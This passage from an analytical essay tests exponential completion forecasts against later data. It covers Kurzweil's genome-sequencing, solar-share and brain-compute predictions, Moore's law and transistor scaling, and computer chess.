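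The last 8 per cent therefore took twenty years, compared with thirteen for the first 92. Sequencing reached one per cent less than a fifth of the way through the period from 1990 to 2023. Sequencing output grew enormously between 2003 and 2022, but most of that growth did not help complete the missing part, because it came from machines that produced even shorter reads than the old ones.

This is only a limited failure of Kurzweil's argument, because biologists most wanted the euchromatic sequence, and NHGRI considered even the draft good enough for most biomedical research. But Scientific American reports that the DNA added later includes genes involved in immune responses and in the growth of larger brains than those of other primates.

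### Costs and counts after the project

Kurzweil treats sequencing costs as another smooth exponential. In Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology*, he writes that the price of sequencing a letter had halved every year since 1990, when it was $10. But in the 2006 lecture, he says the price had fallen to 2 cents by 2004, which is nine halvings in fourteen years, or one every 19 months. The official cost of finished sequence fell slightly more slowly, to 50 cents in 1998 and 9 cents in 2002, halving about every 21 months. Annual halving would have brought it to 4 cents in 1998 and a quarter of a cent in 2002. The price did fall exponentially, but the doubling time in his formula was much too short.

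NHGRI has also published what its centres pay to sequence a whole human genome. The cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, halving every 19 or 20 months. Around the start of 2008 the centres switched to a new generation of machines that read millions of short fragments in parallel. The cost then halved every five months, falling below $8,000 by late 2011. Over the next decade each halving took nearly three years, and in 2022 a genome cost a little over $500.

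Extrapolation would have failed at both turning points. A forecaster in 2007 who extended the trend to late 2011 would have expected a genome to cost about $1.3 million, some 170 times the actual cost. One who extended the 2007–11 trend to 2022 would have expected a genome to cost a hundredth of a cent. Kurzweil can fairly cite the 2008 break as an example of a new technique taking over from an old one, as his theory predicts. But a forecaster can't tell from the theory when that will happen or how long the burst of faster progress will last, and both are needed to forecast a date.

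Forecasts of the number of people sequenced have been no more accurate. In 2014 Venter predicted five million sequenced genomes by 2020. That was probably several times too high, though nobody keeps an official count, and companies and hospitals publish little. The big public programmes were far below that level. Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project reached its target at the end of 2018, and UK Biobank, a research collection of half a million volunteers, released its first 200,000 whole genomes in 2021. Tens of millions of people had bought consumer DNA tests by 2020, but those tests check well under a thousandth of the genome, so they don't count as sequenced genomes.

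*Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (Stephens et al., 2015) estimated that between 100 million and 2 billion human genomes would be sequenced by 2025. That estimate looks clearly too high. UK Biobank and the American *All of Us* programme, two of the largest public collections, had about 900,000 between them by then, and other programmes would need to hold more than a hundred times as many to reach even the low end. The paper noted that the volume of sequence data had been doubling every seven months, and also considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months. Over ten years, these three rates imply growth of more than 100,000-fold, 1,000-fold and 100-fold, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which rate held.

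Cost and demand limited further sequencing. The cost per genome was no longer falling quickly, and each sequence needed someone willing to pay for it, store it and interpret it. With 8 billion people alive, there was no shortage of genomes to sequence. The original project had a single funder that had already decided to pay for all of it.

### The sequence and its medical benefit

Critics of the genome example often reply that the medical benefits came late, even though the sequence was finished on time. Some benefits did come early. By May 2000, geneticists had used the unfinished draft to find genes behind dozens of inherited diseases, according to the Sanger Institute's *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000). Treatments took longer. In 2003 Collins and colleagues imagined that genome science would "soon" begin to reveal the hereditary factors in heart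 disease, cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia, and they spoke of prescriptions tailored to each patient's genes.

By 2011 disappointment was common enough that Kurzweil responded to it in *The new era of health + medicine* (Kurzweil, 2011). He compares genes to lines of code in a program. They work together, so reading them, or finding a fault in one, rarely explains what the program does. He therefore treats understanding the genome as a separate task from reading it. He also lists treatments then in development, including an experimental drug aimed at a mutation in the BRAF gene. The drug had shrunk tumours in 81 per cent of patients with advanced melanoma who carried the mutation, and American regulators approved it later that year.

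His answer is right about biology, but it means giving up the part of the argument that predicted when the benefits would arrive. Kurzweil had made such predictions before. In the 2007 lecture, he expected drugs that block the fat insulin receptor gene, letting people eat freely and stay slim, to be on the market in five to ten years, but none arrived. In Scientific American in 2006, he expected that within 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. It was adding far less than that even before the pandemic, and life expectancy in the United States fell in both 2020 and 2021.

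Kurzweil may be right that knowledge of biology is also growing exponentially, but nobody has proposed a total for understanding the genome, so there is no completion fraction to put into the formula.

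## Solar power's share of world energy

Statisticians publish solar power's share of the world's energy every year, whereas nobody has measured how much of the genome biologists understand. Since 2008 Kurzweil has repeatedly predicted that solar's share would reach 100 per cent, usually by about 2028. Solar output has grown almost as fast as he expected, doubling every 2.2 years on average between 2008 and 2025, but in 2025 solar supplied less than 9 per cent of the world's electricity and less than 2 per cent of its energy.

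### Three forecasts

Kurzweil made the first forecast in February 2008, after he and Google's co-founder Larry Page had studied solar energy for a panel of the US National Academy of Engineering. In Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he says that solar energy use was doubling every two years, and that 20 years of this would multiply it by 1,000 and meet "100 percent of our energy needs". A thousandfold increase reaches 100 per cent only if the starting share is at least 0.1 per cent, and solar supplied 0.06 per cent of electricity and about 0.01 per cent of all energy. The only share Kurzweil gave was about 1 per cent for solar and wind combined, which was right for electricity, but nearly all of it was wind. Doubling every two years until 2028 would have brought solar to about a tenth of the world's 2008 energy use.

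In an early 2011 interview with Lauren Feeney for the environmental magazine Grist, he said solar was at "half a percent of the world's energy". That left eight doublings, or 16 years. He added "another couple of doublings" because people would use more electricity, which made it 20 years. He was switching between energy and electricity, and half a per cent was too high for both. Solar supplied 0.15 per cent of electricity in 2010, the last full year he could have known about, and 0.29 per cent in 2011. Its share of all energy was about a tenth of his figure.

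Ray Kurzweil made the third forecast in a talk at a medical-device trade show in 2016. According to Solar Power World's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance* (2016), he said that solar had grown from 0.5 per cent of the world's energy in 2012 to 2 per cent, "right on schedule", and was now six doublings, or 12 years, from 100 per cent. He thought people who dismissed the half a per cent in 2012 had overlooked exponential growth, as critics of the genome project had. His figure for 2012 was close to solar's share of electricity, 0.43 per cent. But by 2016 that share was 1.3 per cent, so it had tripled in four years when his schedule required it to quadruple. Solar's share of all energy was about 0.2 per cent.

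### The record

The table compares Kurzweil's figures with the actual shares. The last column shows what the share would be if it doubled every two years and reached 100 per cent in 2028, the date the first and third forecasts imply.

| Year | Solar's share, according to Kurzweil | Actual share of electricity | Doubling time since previous row | Actual share of all energy | Path to 100% in 2028 |
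|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.1% (implied) | 0.06% | – | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2011 | 0.5% | 0.29% | 1.3 years | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 2016 | 2% | 1.3% | 2.3 years | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2020 | – | 3.2% | 3.2 years | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| 2025 | – | 8.8% | 3.4 years | 1.7% | 35% |

The electricity shares come from Pew Research Center's *How global energy production is changing in 6 charts* (2026), which uses data from the think tank Ember. The doubling times are for solar's share of electricity, but its share of all energy doubled at nearly the same rate. The 2025 energy share is solar output divided by the total of just over 600 exajoules in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The earlier energy shares use approximate totals, which rise from about 465 exajoules in 2008 to 540 in 2020. An error of a few per cent in these totals would hardly change the shares.

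How statisticians count solar matters more. A coal plant wastes about two-thirds of the energy in its fuel as heat, while a solar panel delivers electricity directly. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) explain in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* that the Energy Institute used to count solar electricity as the amount of fuel a power plant would have burned to produce it, which multiplied the solar figure by about 2.5. Under that method, solar's share of the world's energy would have been about 4 per cent in 2025 and a little over half a per cent in 2016. Kurzweil's starting shares are too high under either method.

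His forecast was accurate for longer when applied to electricity alone. Solar's share of electricity stayed close to the forecast path until 2016, then fell to half the forecast level by 2020 and a quarter by 2025. Total solar output kept pace for longer. It grew from 12 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2008 and was still ahead of a two-year doubling in 2020, but the 2,779 TWh generated in 2025 was only about two-thirds of what the doubling required. Output would have to more than quadruple in three years to complete the thousandfold increase by 2028. If it keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 30 per cent a year, it will get about halfway there. Low-Carbon Power's *10% of global electricity is generated from Solar in 2025/2026* puts output at about 3,150 TWh in the twelve months to September 2026, nearly a tenth of the world's electricity.

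### Why completion was harder to forecast than growth

If solar had doubled every two years from 2 per cent of the world's energy in 2016, it would have reached 45 per cent in 2025. The actual share was 27 times smaller. Kurzweil's starting share was about nine times too high, and growth slower than a doubling every two years accounts for the remaining factor of three. Most of the error was therefore present when he gave the talk, and he could have avoided it by looking up solar's share of energy.

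The approach to 100 per cent doesn't explain the slower doubling. On a logistic curve with that ceiling, the growth rate would have fallen by only about 9 per cent by the time solar reached 9 per cent of electricity, but it fell by more than half. The slowdown was also uneven. Output grew by 21 per cent in 2019, the low point, and by 30 per cent in 2025, which Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) describes as the fastest growth in eight years. Someone who fitted an S-curve in 2019 could easily have mistaken the dip for the start of the plateau.

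Solar's size is one reason a two-year doubling became so difficult. Doubling every two years requires growth of 41 per cent a year, which in 2025 would have meant adding nearly 890 TWh, more than the 849 TWh rise in the world's electricity demand. While solar was small, it could grow by meeting part of the new demand. At this rate it would also have had to replace existing power plants, many of which are cheap to keep running because their owners have already paid for them. Solar added 636 TWh that year, enough to meet three-quarters of the new demand.

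World electricity generation also rose by about 45 per cent between 2011 and 2025, though this mattered less. It meant that solar needed roughly half a doubling more to reach a given share, and Kurzweil had allowed for two extra doublings in 2011, which was more than enough.

A bigger difficulty is that most energy use isn't electric. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*, put electricity at about 22 per cent of the energy that reaches consumers. The rest is mainly fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. Solar can supply these uses only after people replace cars, boilers and furnaces with electric ones, or someone finds a cheap way to make fuel from electricity. Cheaper panels speed up that replacement only indirectly. Solar was the largest contributor to the growth in energy supply in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth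 was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), but coal, oil and gas also reached record levels.

Evans and Nam note, in Kurzweil's favour, that an electric economy could do the same work with far less energy, because so much of the energy in fossil fuels turns into waste heat. Solar would therefore never need to supply 600 exajoules. But even if the energy required were less than half that, solar would be only one or two doublings closer to supplying it all.

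The time of day also matters, because panels in the same region produce most of their electricity around midday. Once they cover midday demand, an additional panel competes mainly with other panels. The midday price falls, and grid operators sometimes have to turn panels off, so the new panel earns less than the earlier ones did. Batteries help by storing midday electricity for the evening, and their price fell by 20 per cent in 2024 and another 45 per cent in 2025. Still, Ember estimates that the batteries added worldwide in 2025 could move only 14 per cent of that year's new solar output to other hours. In Chile and Australia, the share was over 50 per cent.

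When asked about limits, Kurzweil usually answers that meeting all the world's energy needs would take only one ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He is right that there is enough sunlight, but other things limit solar power's growth. *Beyond 2050*, a study of future solar and wind capacity, expects growth to level off because energy demand may stabilise, developers will use up the best sites, and grids will have trouble absorbing the output. In *The coming solar era in numbers*, Hoekstra finds that the combined market share of solar and wind has been growing remarkably steadily, by 12 per cent a year. Extending the trend gives 100 per cent in 2040. Even Hoekstra, who is best known for criticising official forecasts as too low, calls this impossible, because competitors become harder to dislodge from the niches that suit them.

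### Objections from the time

The economist Arnold Kling responded on Econlib to the first forecast in March 2008. He argued that the doubling would stop if nobody found an efficient form of solar power that could work on a large scale, and should speed up if somebody did. He thought it would be "very lucky" for solar to average a doubling every two years for twenty years. It has come close, averaging one every 2.2 years for seventeen years. But Kling was right that the rate would not stay constant, since doublings took 1.3 years at first and more than three later.

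His own forecasts were worse. He expected large-scale solar to become a good investment in 15 to 25 years, probably with the help of engineered organisms, and he thought wind would never be economical. Ordinary solar panels became a good investment without engineered organisms, and wind supplied 8.6 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025.

Kling's readers argued about cost. One put solar at $11,000 per kilowatt installed, compared with $400 for a gas turbine, and thought the price was hardly falling. Another replied that the manufacturer First Solar was already making panels for about $1 per watt, so a complete installation would cost around $2,000 per kilowatt. The second reader judged the price trend better. In Pew's figures, the average panel price fell from $4.61 per watt in 2008 to $0.83 in 2013 and $0.26 in 2024. A few years after the forecast, PV Tech's *Could Kurzweil be right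 about solar, the Google of energy?* reported that installed capacity had grown from 16 to 104 gigawatts (GW).

A more basic objection was that Kurzweil had confused falling cost with growing use. His law of accelerating returns described how much an information technology can do per dollar. He called solar an information technology, then applied the doubling to the amount of solar energy in use, which depends on what people need and buy. One reader of Kling's post also doubted that solar had the kind of feedback loop that computing has.

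In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that solar energy grows exponentially because its cost per watt keeps falling. This is partly true. Between 2008 and 2024, the price of panels halved about every four years while output doubled about every two, and output probably wouldn't have grown so fast if the price hadn't fallen. But between 2004 and 2008, output more than quadrupled even though the price rose slightly. European subsidies drove much of that growth. Cost and use can therefore change at very different rates, and neither matched the yearly doubling of price-performance that Kurzweil expected of information technologies.

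Morris (2016), in *Ray Kurzweil*, made a simpler objection to the 2016 forecast. Six doublings from 2 per cent would give solar power 128 per cent of the market, and Morris thought even 100 per cent was extremely unlikely.

### Official outlooks

Although Kurzweil was far too optimistic about completion, the most influential official outlooks greatly underestimated solar's growth. These came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. In the main scenario of its 2018 World Energy Outlook, annual additions of solar capacity decline slowly to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

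Solar additions were around 100 GW a year in 2018. A forecaster who expected them to double every two years would have predicted about 1,100 GW for 2025. That is nearly twice the actual figure, but the IEA's scenario was too low by a factor of more than six.

The 2018 edition was typical. Hoekstra has for years plotted each outlook against actual solar additions. Additions rose steeply, but each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure and assumed little or no further growth. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland checked every edition from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the IEA had been largely accurate about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar. Even in the IEA's most ambitious scenario, a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world had already added 593 GW in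 2024.

In the IEA's defense, its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one in 2018 assumed that governments would keep their current policies and renew them when they expired. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, doubts that this assumption explains the lack of growth in the scenario. He asks why, if policy had caused the past growth, the same policies would suddenly produce none. He also argues that even with constant additions of 100 GW a year, manufacturers would gain experience and panels would get cheaper, so people should buy more of them. He suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a grid could absorb.

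The IEA has since raised its forecasts. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, its 2022 forecast for all renewables was 76 per cent higher than its 2020 one, which the agency attributed to the energy crisis and new policies. But it still projects flat annual solar additions. In its November 2025 outlook, as TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports, additions under current policies stay at around 540 GW a year, less than the world added in 2025. A flat line is now a more reasonable guess than it used to be, because additions grew by only 12 per cent in 2025 and China accounted for 61 per cent of them, so a change in Chinese policy could stop the growth.

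Kurzweil and the IEA made opposite mistakes about politics. Kurzweil told Feeney that political obstacles wouldn't affect the trend, while the IEA assumed in its scenarios that almost nothing except policy could affect it. Solar's growth seems to have depended on subsidies before 2008 and on cheaper panels since then.

### How fast countries have grown

Others have looked for limits to solar's growth in countries that adopted it early. Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, fitted S-curves to the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95 per cent of the world's electricity. For each country past its inflection point, they measured how much solar it added per year at its fastest, as a share of its total electricity supply. The average peak was 0.6 per cent a year, and the middle half of countries fell between 0.4 and 0.9 per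 cent. At 0.6 per cent a year, solar would take more than 160 years to grow from nothing to all of a country's electricity supply.

Solar's peak growth was highest in Chile, at 1.8 per cent of electricity supply a year, but the researchers found that large countries rarely exceeded Japan's 1.1 per cent. Most countries where solar had taken off were already past their inflection points. Solar did not grow faster in countries that started later, even though panels were cheaper by then. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* suggests that whatever had delayed solar in those countries, such as unfavourable politics or economic conditions, also slowed its growth once it arrived. The researchers doubted that the world as a whole could match its fastest countries. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C required solar to grow by more than 1.4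 per cent of world electricity supply a year.

The world passed that rate within a few years. In 2025 the increase in solar output was 2 per cent of world electricity supply, more than Chile's record in the study. China's increase was about 3 per cent of its own supply. Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that Pakistan's solar share rose from 3 to 22 per cent in four years, nearly 5 percentage points a year. Low-Carbon Power puts the share at only about 10 per cent, probably because it misses many rooftop panels, but even that would mean faster growth than Chile's peak.

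The peaks that Cherp and colleagues measured were real, but many turned out not to be final. This may be partly due to the usual bias of early S-curve fits, but cheap Chinese panels also arrived after the data ended. Several of the same researchers have since changed their model. *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026) describes long periods of fairly steady growth interrupted by pulses of faster growth. Completion forecasts depend heavily on whether 2025 belongs to a pulse. Solar will take about 45 years to cover today's electricity supply if it keeps adding 2 per cent of that supply each year, but only about ten years if its output keeps doubling every three years.

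## Transistors and computing power

Transistors are the microscopic switches that do a chip's calculations. The number on the most complex chips has been doubling steadily since about 1960, but it has no fixed total to reach, unlike solar power's share of the world's energy, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Nobody can say what fraction of the work is done, so forecasting completion requires choosing a threshold, such as the computing power needed to beat the world chess champion.

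### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that by 1975 the cheapest way to make electronic components would be to put 65,000 of them on one chip. Putting more components on a chip spreads the packaging cost over more of them, but it also makes the chip more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. At any given time, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year. Moore had only five data points, the first a single transistor, and he extended the trend to 1975 because a magazine had asked him for a ten-year forecast.

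Other experts' forecasts were less consistent. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalls a 1964 panel at which one executive expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates a year, another expected 250,000 gates on each wafer of silicon, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry would spend $30,000 a year on manufacturing. Moore had thought the forecast of 250,000 gates per wafer was ridiculous, but it came true. The forecast of 750 million gates a year, which he had found perceptive, was far too low because hardly anyone foresaw how many chips people would buy.

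In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that chips had kept to his line. However, his latest point was a memory chip, and the microprocessors released in 1974 had only 3,000 to 8,000 transistors. In a history of the law, Mollick (2006) also notes that Moore's graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because no chip from those years came close to the line. Moore was tracking the most complex chips that companies could make economically, so he had a reason to leave out simpler ones, but the omission made progress look smoother than it was.

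Moore also made a new forecast in his 1975 talk, this time based on the causes of the growth since 1959 and not only on the trend. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. The latest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to two by the end of the decade.

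Moore was right about the new doubling time, but the slowdown came immediately. He had expected yearly doubling to continue for a few more years because Intel was developing charge-coupled devices, a denser type of memory chip. "I knew too much," he wrote later. The chips turned out to lose data when stray particles from their own packaging hit them.

The revision greatly changed the long-run forecast. Starting from 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every year would put about 150 billion billion on a chip in 2026, over 400 million times as many as Nvidia's latest graphics processor has. Doubling every two years would put 3 trillion on a chip, about nine times as many as the Nvidia processor has.

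### Transistor counts since 1971

The table follows microprocessors until 2010 and then Nvidia's graphics processors, the kind of chip that now does much of the world's AI computing.

| Period | First chip | Last chip | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–79 | Intel 4004: 2,250 | Motorola 68000: 68,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1979–89 | Motorola 68000: 68,000 | Intel 80486: 1.2 million | 2.4 years |
| 1989–2000 | Intel 80486: 1.2 million | Pentium 4: 42 million | 2.1 years |
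| 2000–10 | Pentium 4: 42 million | Six-core Core i7: 1.2 billion | 2.1 years |
| 2010–20 | Nvidia GF100: 3.2 billion | Nvidia A100: 54 billion | 2.4 years |
| 2020–26 | Nvidia A100: 54 billion | Nvidia Rubin: 336 billion | 2.3 years |

The number of transistors per chip doubled 27 times in the 55 years from the first chip to the last, or about once every two years. Choosing different chips can change the doubling time for a single decade by half a year or more.

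The latest figure also depends on what counts as a chip. According to NVIDIA, Rubin is two pieces of silicon joined in one package, each as large as the printing equipment allows. The number of transistors per piece of silicon has doubled only every 3.7 years since 2020. This fits the slower arrival of new manufacturing generations, each of which roughly halves the area of a transistor. The economist Kenneth Flamm finds that a new generation arrived about every three years before 1995, every two years from then until 2014, and every four years since. Transistors have been shrinking more slowly for over a decade, and companies have kept increasing the number per chip partly by using more silicon.

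### Clock speed and heat

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and its voltage to 0.7 of their old values. Its area halves, so twice as many fit on a chip, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

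Capacitance is the amount of charge the circuit must move for each volt, and it also falls to 0.7 of its old value. Each transistor's power therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, so twice as many transistors produce no more heat than before. Moore made a short version of this argument in 1965 when he asked whether a chip with tens of thousands of components would overheat.

This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors designed for lower voltages leak more current when they are off, and eventually they leaked too much for engineers to keep lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat.

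Engineers avoided this mainly by no longer raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Clock speed had risen from 740,000 cycles in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached 6.2 billion, and only in short bursts. At the earlier rate of growth, they would have reached more than 600 billion.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes clock speed among its exponential trends, which a commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists as one of his mistakes. Another replies that computing power per dollar is what matters, and that newer processors far outperformed the Pentium 4 despite slower clocks. That is a fair defence, but the gains had become harder to use, because extra processors on a chip help only when programmers can divide the work between them, while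 a faster clock speeds up every program.

### Cost per transistor

Moore considered his law "really about economics", and by that standard it may have ended more than a decade ago. Finished silicon sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, so fitting more transistors onto it made each one cheaper. By the mid-2000s the average transistor cost a hundred-thousandth of a cent. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the usual decline in price per transistor at 20 to 30 per cent a year.

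In *28 nm*, Or-Bach (2014) argued that the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation would be the last to make transistors cheaper. He runs a company that promotes a different way of building chips, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he also reports that Google's Milind Shah told an engineering conference in 2023 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nanometres and stayed flat. Mass production at that generation began in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. If the old rate of decline had continued from then until 2026, transistors would now be 20 to 150 times cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* finds that the cost is now rising at the newest generations.

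Outsiders can't easily check these figures because manufacturers keep their costs secret. Greg Yeric of ARM Research pointed out in a talk for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law that all the graphs of rising costs came from one model-based report, according to Cadence, which sells chip-design software. Intel said at the time that its costs were on track. Shah's later finding makes a stall likely, though its exact date and size are uncertain.

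### What kept the count rising

At first, nobody planned the pace of new chip generations. According to Moore, chip makers gradually noticed that a new generation arrived every three years and made this the goal of a shared industry roadmap. Since a company that fell behind would have slower and more expensive chips, each tried to get ahead by moving to a new generation every two years, and transistors shrank faster. In 2002 Intel's former chief executive Craig Barrett called Moore's law "a fundamental expectation that everybody at Intel buys into", according to the Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50*. Mollick gives much of the credit for the pace to foreign competition from the late 1970s onward.

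A shared target was not enough to ensure progress, since the roadmap also projected faster clock speeds than chips reached. Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, also grew less than projected. Moore said in 1975 that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips, and a colleague later noted that this rate implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The largest wafers in commercial use are about 12 inches across. In 2006 Moore expected 18-inch wafers next, but Flamm notes that they never arrived.

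The industry also needed a succession of new techniques, which is the sequence of overlapping S-curves that Kurzweil's theory describes. By the mid-2000s the insulating layer inside a transistor was a couple of molecules thick, and current leaked through it. Intel was testing a material that could form a thicker layer with better performance and less than a hundredth of the leakage. According to TechInsights, such materials were followed by transistors that stand up from the surface like fins, transistors whose controlling electrode surrounds the channel on all sides, and packages that join several pieces of silicon.

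Each doubling took more work than the last, though. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's article on an earlier version of the study, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), says research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of researchers must double about every ten years to keep density doubling every two years. At today's productivity, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years for a single doubling.

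Anyone who extends the trend is therefore also predicting that companies will keep spending more on research and equipment. Moore warned in 2006 that equipment costs were rising faster than the industry's revenue. So far, demand for AI chips has helped pay for the increase.

People have often predicted the end of Moore's law too early. Around 1959, Moore concluded that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would produce no working devices. Mollick reports that the industry once expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s. Some firms developed expensive alternatives, but manufacturers still use photolithography. In 2014 Or-Bach noted that most predictions of the law's end named the 7-nanometre generation and the year 2020. Chips of that generation went into mass production in 2018, and the number of transistors in the largest graphics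 processors has grown more than sixfold since 2020. These forecasters often had good evidence that a particular method was reaching its limit, but they underestimated how far engineers could improve or replace it.

### Computer chess

Chess provided a much better threshold than any transistor count because its ratings measure people and machines on the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available points.

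Chess programs of the 1980s chose moves by examining positions that might follow. Looking one half-move further ahead meant examining roughly six times as many positions, even after the program skipped lines that could not affect its choice. In experiments, each doubling of speed allowed a deeper search and raised a program's rating by a fairly regular amount, commonly put at 50 to 70 points. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced roughly linear growth in playing strength.

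In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998. He later explained that machines had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans had stayed at the same level. Dividing the gap between their ratings by 45 gave the number of years left, and an error of 100 points in the gap would move the date by about two years. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

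The best human rating had indeed barely risen, from Bobby Fischer's 2,785 in 1972 to about 2,800 for Kasparov when he lost. Programs had closed most of the gap before Kurzweil's book appeared, rising from about 1,500 in the late 1960s to about 2,550 by the end of the 1980s. He was extending a twenty-year record by less than ten years. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had no such record when they predicted in 1958 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

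In a retelling quoted in the *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, Kurzweil credits "the relentless doubling of computer power every year". Chess computers sped up at roughly that rate. Deep Blue's predecessor examined about 700,000 positions a second in 1988 and Deep Blue about 200 million in 1997, which is eight doublings in nine years. But Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips, so much of the increase came from IBM's willingness to build them. A program on an ordinary computer did not beat a reigning champion in a match until 2006. If Kurzweil's forecast had been about affordable machines, it would have been eight years too early.

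Success at chess also brought computers less general ability than some had expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

### Matching the brain

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec used the same method to forecast when machines would reach human-level intelligence. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computing power until it reached that number.

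In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second to match the human brain. Ten years later he raised the estimate to 100 trillion, based on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 20,000 trillion. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level around 2023.

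| Forecast | Calculations per second | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988), $10 million computer | 10 trillion | before 2010 | A university cluster costing about $5 million did it in 2003 |
| Moravec (1988), $1,000 computer | 10 trillion | 2030 | A $500 games console did it in 2020 |
| Moravec (1998), cheap computer | 100 trillion | 2020s | A $2,000 graphics card did it in 2025 |
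| Kurzweil (2001), $1,000 computer | 20,000 trillion | about 2023 | A $1,000 graphics card managed about 56 trillion in 2025 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, if anything too cautious. Kurzweil's was too optimistic by a factor of about 350 for the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic used in the table, though the size of the error depends on what counts as a calculation. AI programs can often use four-bit numbers, which take only 16 values, and NVIDIA says Rubin can do up to 50,000 trillion calculations a second with them. That is more than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, but Rubin costs far more than $1,000. Even with four-bit numbers, the $1,000 card falls short by a factor of ten or more.

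The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200 to 2,000, or about 8 to 11 doublings. With a doubling time of two years, that difference moves the forecast date by 15 to 22 years. In chess, forecasters could use the machines' rising ratings to correct their estimate of the gap. Nobody had a similar scale for general intelligence, so a forecaster could not tell from the machines of 1990 or 2000 whether either estimate was close.

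When computers reached Moravec's first threshold in 2003, no program had anything like human-level intelligence. Moravec had expected software to improve as researchers got cheaper and faster machines. Kurzweil allowed extra time for researchers to learn how the brain works, and set his date for human-level AI at 2029. Neither man could calculate from the hardware trend how long these advances would take.

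## Forecasts of completion that failed

Moravec and Kurzweil were wrong about how soon better software would follow, but the computing power they extrapolated kept growing. World population, nuclear power and fusion research grew exponentially or faster for decades, but that trend ended long before they reached the forecast totals. The campaign against polio and the development of self-driving cars made most of their progress quickly, then stalled on the remainder. Of these last five forecasts, only the one for population came from extending a curve. The others were official projections, targets and company promises, based on plans and costs as well as past growth.

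### An infinite population in 2026

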